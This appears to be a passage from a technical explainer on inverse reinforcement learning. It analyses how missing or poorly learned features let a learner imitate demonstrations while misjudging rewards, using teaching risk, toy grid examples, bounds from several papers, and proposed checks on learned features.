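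Haug and colleagues prove that if the learner matches the teacher's totals to within ε in its own features, the gap in return is less than

ε/σ(A) + ρD.

Here D is the largest distance between the true feature totals of any two policies, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales the differences it does not erase. In the small world, D is 1.27, the distance between the totals for T1 and T2. For an exact match, the bound is 1.27 in the original units, compared with an actual gap of 0.9.

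When features are missing, an optimal demonstration may not be the safest one to learn from. In one of Haug and colleagues' examples, five cells in a row have rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Runs start in any cell with equal probability, and the learner can only see whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal policy goes right and alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average of 0.75. A policy that goes left and alternates between the first two cells looks the same to the learner but averages −0.75.

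If the teacher instead alternates between the middle cell and the fourth, the only other deterministic policy that matches alternates between the middle cell and the second. The two policies average 0.25 and −0.25, respectively. This demonstration is worse, but it limits how badly the learner can do.

A missing feature can't always be detected from the demonstrations. Haug and colleagues prove that if the teaching risk is above zero and the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary, the teacher's optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. In a finite world, the set has corners, and the result can fail. In the small world, for example, the set is a triangle, and the route to T3 is optimal under the learner's weights (1, 1) although the teaching risk is 0.58.

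Failing to find weights that explain the demonstrations is still a useful warning that the features may be incomplete, as when the small world had only its first feature. But the features may be incomplete even when such weights are found.

Haug and colleagues tested the teaching risk in a 20-by-20 grid with 100 regions, each with its own feature. They gave each learner between 1 and 100 random mixtures of these features and trained it with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm. Returns varied less when the teaching risk was lower, but they were often high even when the risk was large. Learners with poor features did better when there was little discounting. Haug and colleagues explain that such a learner only needs to find a high-reward region, even a distant one.

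They also let the teacher add features one at a time, each time choosing from a set of 70 the one that lowered the risk most. This clearly outperformed adding features at random and did almost as well as simulating the learner with every candidate feature, which took much longer. But calculating the risk requires w*, which the teacher knows and an observer doing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does not.

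### What different training signals preserve

When no teacher supplies the missing features, their content depends on the training loss. The table shows whether a low loss forces T3 and T4 to have different features, assuming that the two exits look different and that reaching either one ends the run.

| Training signal | What the features must do | Must they separate T3 from T4? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | Predict the next state, given the action | No, because no state follows an exit |
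| Inverse dynamics | Identify the action between two states | Yes, if different actions lead to T3 and T4 |
| Reconstruction | Reproduce the current state | Yes, but a small visual difference adds little to the loss |
| Temporal distance | Give the number of steps between states | No, because both are one step from X and neither leads to the other |
| Successor measures | Predict which states a policy will visit | Yes, if there are enough features |
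| Practice rewards | Give each practice reward as a weighted sum | Only if a practice task rewards them differently |
| Many demonstrators | Give rewards that explain each demonstrator's choices | Only if the recorded choices favour one over the other |

Forward dynamics, the signal that worked best for SFM, fails here because the run ends. In a task that continues, the features must preserve any lasting difference that appears in the next state, but they could still drop a brief event that doesn't affect that state, such as the sound of a collision. Inverse dynamics can miss other things, such as the cars around the one being driven, because that car's steering can be inferred from its own change of position.

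Even if the features preserve the whole state, the true reward may not be a weighted sum of them. In forward dynamics and reconstruction, a neural network takes the features as input and can combine them nonlinearly, but the reward model can only weight and add them.

Suppose the only feature is 1 at T1, 2 at T3, 3 at T2 and 0 before the exits. A network could identify the exit from this number, but no weight makes T3 better than both T1 and T2. Matching the demonstrator's feature total also fails, because that total is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a learner that divides its runs evenly between T1 and T2 has the same total on average. That learner earns 0.9 instead of 1.44.

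Temporal-distance features suit a demonstrator that wants to reach a particular state g. The squared distance to g is

‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖² = ‖φ(s)‖² − 2φ(s)·φ(g) + ‖φ(g)‖².

A reward for reducing this distance is therefore a weighted sum of the features, the squared length of the feature vector and a constant. These features are less suitable when the demonstrator cares about the difference between neighbouring states. For example, the road and the pavement may be only one step apart, so their features are similar.

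Successor measures depend on which states policies reach, so they can distinguish any states that different policies visit at different rates. With too few features, though, they poorly approximate rewards that depend on fine detail.

Practice rewards provide the most direct evidence about the span of the features. If the features reproduce every practice reward, they also reproduce every weighted sum of those rewards. Whether a new goal is such a sum depends on the exact form of its reward. In the highway environment of Abdulhai and colleagues, for instance, the demonstrator had a new combination of target speed, distance and lane. If the penalty for speed v is the squared difference from the target speed, it is a weighted sum of v², v and a constant, so practice with three target speeds covers every other target. If the penalty is the absolute difference, its graph has a kink at the target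 speed, and no weighted sum of practice penalties can produce a kink at a new speed.

With many demonstrators, the learner can learn features from their recorded choices instead of from practice rewards, but the demonstrators must differ in the relative weights they give to what they care about. If every driver weights speed and harm in the same proportion, a single feature combining the two explains all their choices. The learner could not use that feature to describe a new driver who gives harm more weight relative to speed.

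### The cost of more features

The third feature in the T4 example makes imitation safe but also adds an unknown weight. If an optimal demonstrator chose T3 when it could have gone to T4, then w₃ ≤ 0, but the weight could be 0, −1 or −100. The original two weights are still ambiguous, so the same recordings are now consistent with a larger set of rewards.

A softmax demonstrator would reveal more. With weights (1, 1, −1), it would go from X to T3 in 52% of visits, to T1 in 29% and to T4 in 19%. The natural logarithm of 19/52 is about −1, which gives the third weight. In general, determining k weights requires at least k independent comparisons.

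Matching more features can also require more recordings. In Abbeel and Ng's worst-case formula, going from two features to 128 raises the number of recordings from the earlier figure of about 175,000 to about 22 million.

Scaling every feature vector to length 1 limits the sampling error in the vector of totals regardless of the number of features, but it can increase B in the bound. If 128 features share that length equally, each has a size of about 0.09, so a reward that depends on only one of them needs a weight about 11 times as large. SFM still learned from a single recording because its demonstrator was a deterministic policy, whose runs probably differed little.

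The same trade-off appears when people supply reward labels instead of demonstrations. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, fit the weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. They bound the error in the predicted reward by a multiple of

α√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where Λ is the penalty times the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled transitions. The square root is small when the labels cover similar features. The factor α grows roughly with the square root of the number of features, and so does the typical square root for labelled transitions. Apart from logarithmic factors, doubling the number of features therefore takes about four times as many labels to keep the same bound.

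A penalty on the weights, such as the one in inverse temporal-difference (ITD) learning, can keep unnecessary features from affecting the inferred reward, but it can also remove necessary ones. In the T4 example, the optimal demonstrator's choice is consistent with w₃ = 0, which has the smallest penalty. Unless the method also requires T3 to be strictly better than T4, the two will be equal under the inferred reward.

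Using few features makes inference easier, but the learner may be confident and wrong. Suppose T4 first appears after the demonstrations. A learner with two features and inferred weights of (1, 1) would value it at 1.6, the same as T3. If the learner also had the third feature, it would find that this feature was always zero during the demonstrations, so w₃ could be any number. It could then avoid T4 or ask for more information.

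The right number of features depends on the learner's task. A learner that only imitates in the demonstrator's environment does not need the reward weights and can use many features. A learner that must optimize the reward in a new environment needs evidence about the weight of each additional feature that matters there.

### Are diverse features rich enough?

Jain and colleagues cite the returns from their experiments as support for the claim that the demonstrator's reward will lie in the span of diverse features. But a high return does not show that the reward lies in that span.

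With the two random features from the earlier example, a learner can imitate the demonstrator perfectly even though no weights express the demonstrator's reward. The features' values are (1.1, −1.2) at T1, (−0.7, 0.4) at T2 and (0.3, 0.5) at T3. To match the demonstrator's totals for both features, the learner must go to T3 every time, so it earns the full 1.44. The only weights that give the correct reward of 1 at both T1 and T2 are (−4, −4.5), and these give −3.45 at T3 instead of 1.6.

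Imitation only requires that policies that match the demonstrator's feature totals also earn a similar return. This is guaranteed if the true reward is a linear combination of the features, but it can also hold if the features identify the demonstrator's behaviour uniquely. The returns Jain and colleagues report therefore support the conclusion that their features distinguished good from bad behaviour well enough on ten tasks, but don't establish that the reward was linear in those features.

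Jain and colleagues cite the paper that introduced Hilbert features as an example of the representation learning their claim refers to. In their tests, Hilbert features had the lowest average return of the six kinds. The reward may still have been in the span of these features, but using a method for learning diverse features is not enough to ensure good imitation.

Jain and colleagues could have measured the residual, which the returns don't determine, by comparing the true reward with its projection onto the features in many states. The simulator supplies the true reward, and their paper includes the formula for the projection.

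### Checks on learned features

A regression of a known reward on the features should fit the weights on some states and measure the error on others. The largest error on those other states estimates δ in the imitation bound. The mean error can be small even when the features omit an important part of the reward. If T4 makes up 1% of the exits in the test data and the other predictions are exact, weights of (1, 1) have a mean squared error of 0.01 but an error of 1 at T4.

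A narrow confidence interval can also be misleading when the reward is outside the span, because the bound of Zhang and colleagues assumes that it is inside. With thousands of labels divided evenly between T3 and T4, the regression would predict about 1.1 for both exits with little apparent uncertainty, and both predictions would be off by 0.5.

The test must also include states that the demonstrator avoids. Liu and colleagues make this point about an imperfect reward that correlates with the true one on the states a reference policy visits. Let c be the correlation, let m be a new policy's average predicted reward, and let χ² measure how far its occupancy has moved from the reference policy's. With both rewards scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and the predicted reward averaging zero under the reference policy, the new policy's improvement in true reward is at least

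cm − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − m²).

Suppose the demonstrator is the reference policy, c = 0.95 and m = 1. If χ² = 5, the formula guarantees that the new policy improves on the demonstrator by at least 0.33. If χ² = 17, the lower limit is −0.30, so the new policy could be worse. If the new policy goes somewhere the demonstrator never goes, such as T4, the formula gives no guarantee.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured the error in BASIS's predicted rewards and found it was lower than the baselines' in all three environments. But they inferred the weights from demonstrations instead of fitting them to the true reward, so the error reflects both missing features and wrong weights.

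Filos and colleagues came closer in their CoinGrid transfer test, where the agent fitted its weights to observed rewards. The agent achieved full return after one episode, which shows that the features could express the new goals well enough for it to act on them. However, the agent's own rewards had also helped to train those features.

A researcher can also train a new agent on the inferred reward after changing the dynamics. Suppose X now leads to T4 wherever it used to lead to T3. The best available return is then 0.9, at T1 or T2. An agent with the two original features and weights of (1, 1) would go to T4 and earn 0.54, which would reveal the omission.

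Filos and colleagues trained new agents on the rewards from ITD learning, but in the same kinds of environment as the demonstrations. Tran and colleagues changed the environment in their recommender system, and their method maintained its return. The reward that Rolland and colleagues inferred also passed a test under a new wind pattern, but it had a separate value for each state, so the result provides little evidence about learned features.

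Another check is to break correlations that hold throughout the demonstrations. Suppose every exit has a sign whose size equals the exit's second feature, and the network learns the size of the sign instead. The two are identical in every recording. If we move the sign from T2 to T1, a learner with weights (1, 1) will value T1 at 2 and go there, although T1's true reward is still 1. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the learner acted in the same simulator as the demonstrator, so correlations of this kind stayed intact. Practice tasks can break some of them in advance. From the Fruit-Picking tasks, for example, the learner could tell that the types of fruit have separate rewards.

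Holding out whole goals tests whether the features extend beyond the objectives used to train them. Abdulhai and colleagues did this in all three environments. In Fruit-Picking, the BASIS learner fell well short of the demonstrator, even though the new goal only combined fruits that practice tasks had already rewarded. A harder test would omit green fruit from the practice tasks and then introduce a demonstrator who wants it. Barreto and colleagues ran a similar test in a 3D room, but with observed rewards. Two types of object always had equal rewards in the base tasks, and the loss in transfer was generally small.

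These checks all used simulated demonstrators. Lee and colleagues learned features from clinicians' treatment records, but they had no true reward to check them against. The features could still miss part of a clinician's objective, despite the match with clinicians' doses and the experts' approval of the inferred reward. For example, a clinician might consider a patient's wishes, which the recorded measurements might not reflect.

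When the demonstrator is a person, a researcher can search for states with nearly the same features and ask the person whether those states are equally good. A single answer about T3 and T4 would reveal the harm that the features miss. The learner could then get a new feature, which Haug and colleagues compare to installing another sensor. If T3 and T4 look identical in the recorded states, the learner needs an actual new sensor, because no feature computed from those states can separate them.
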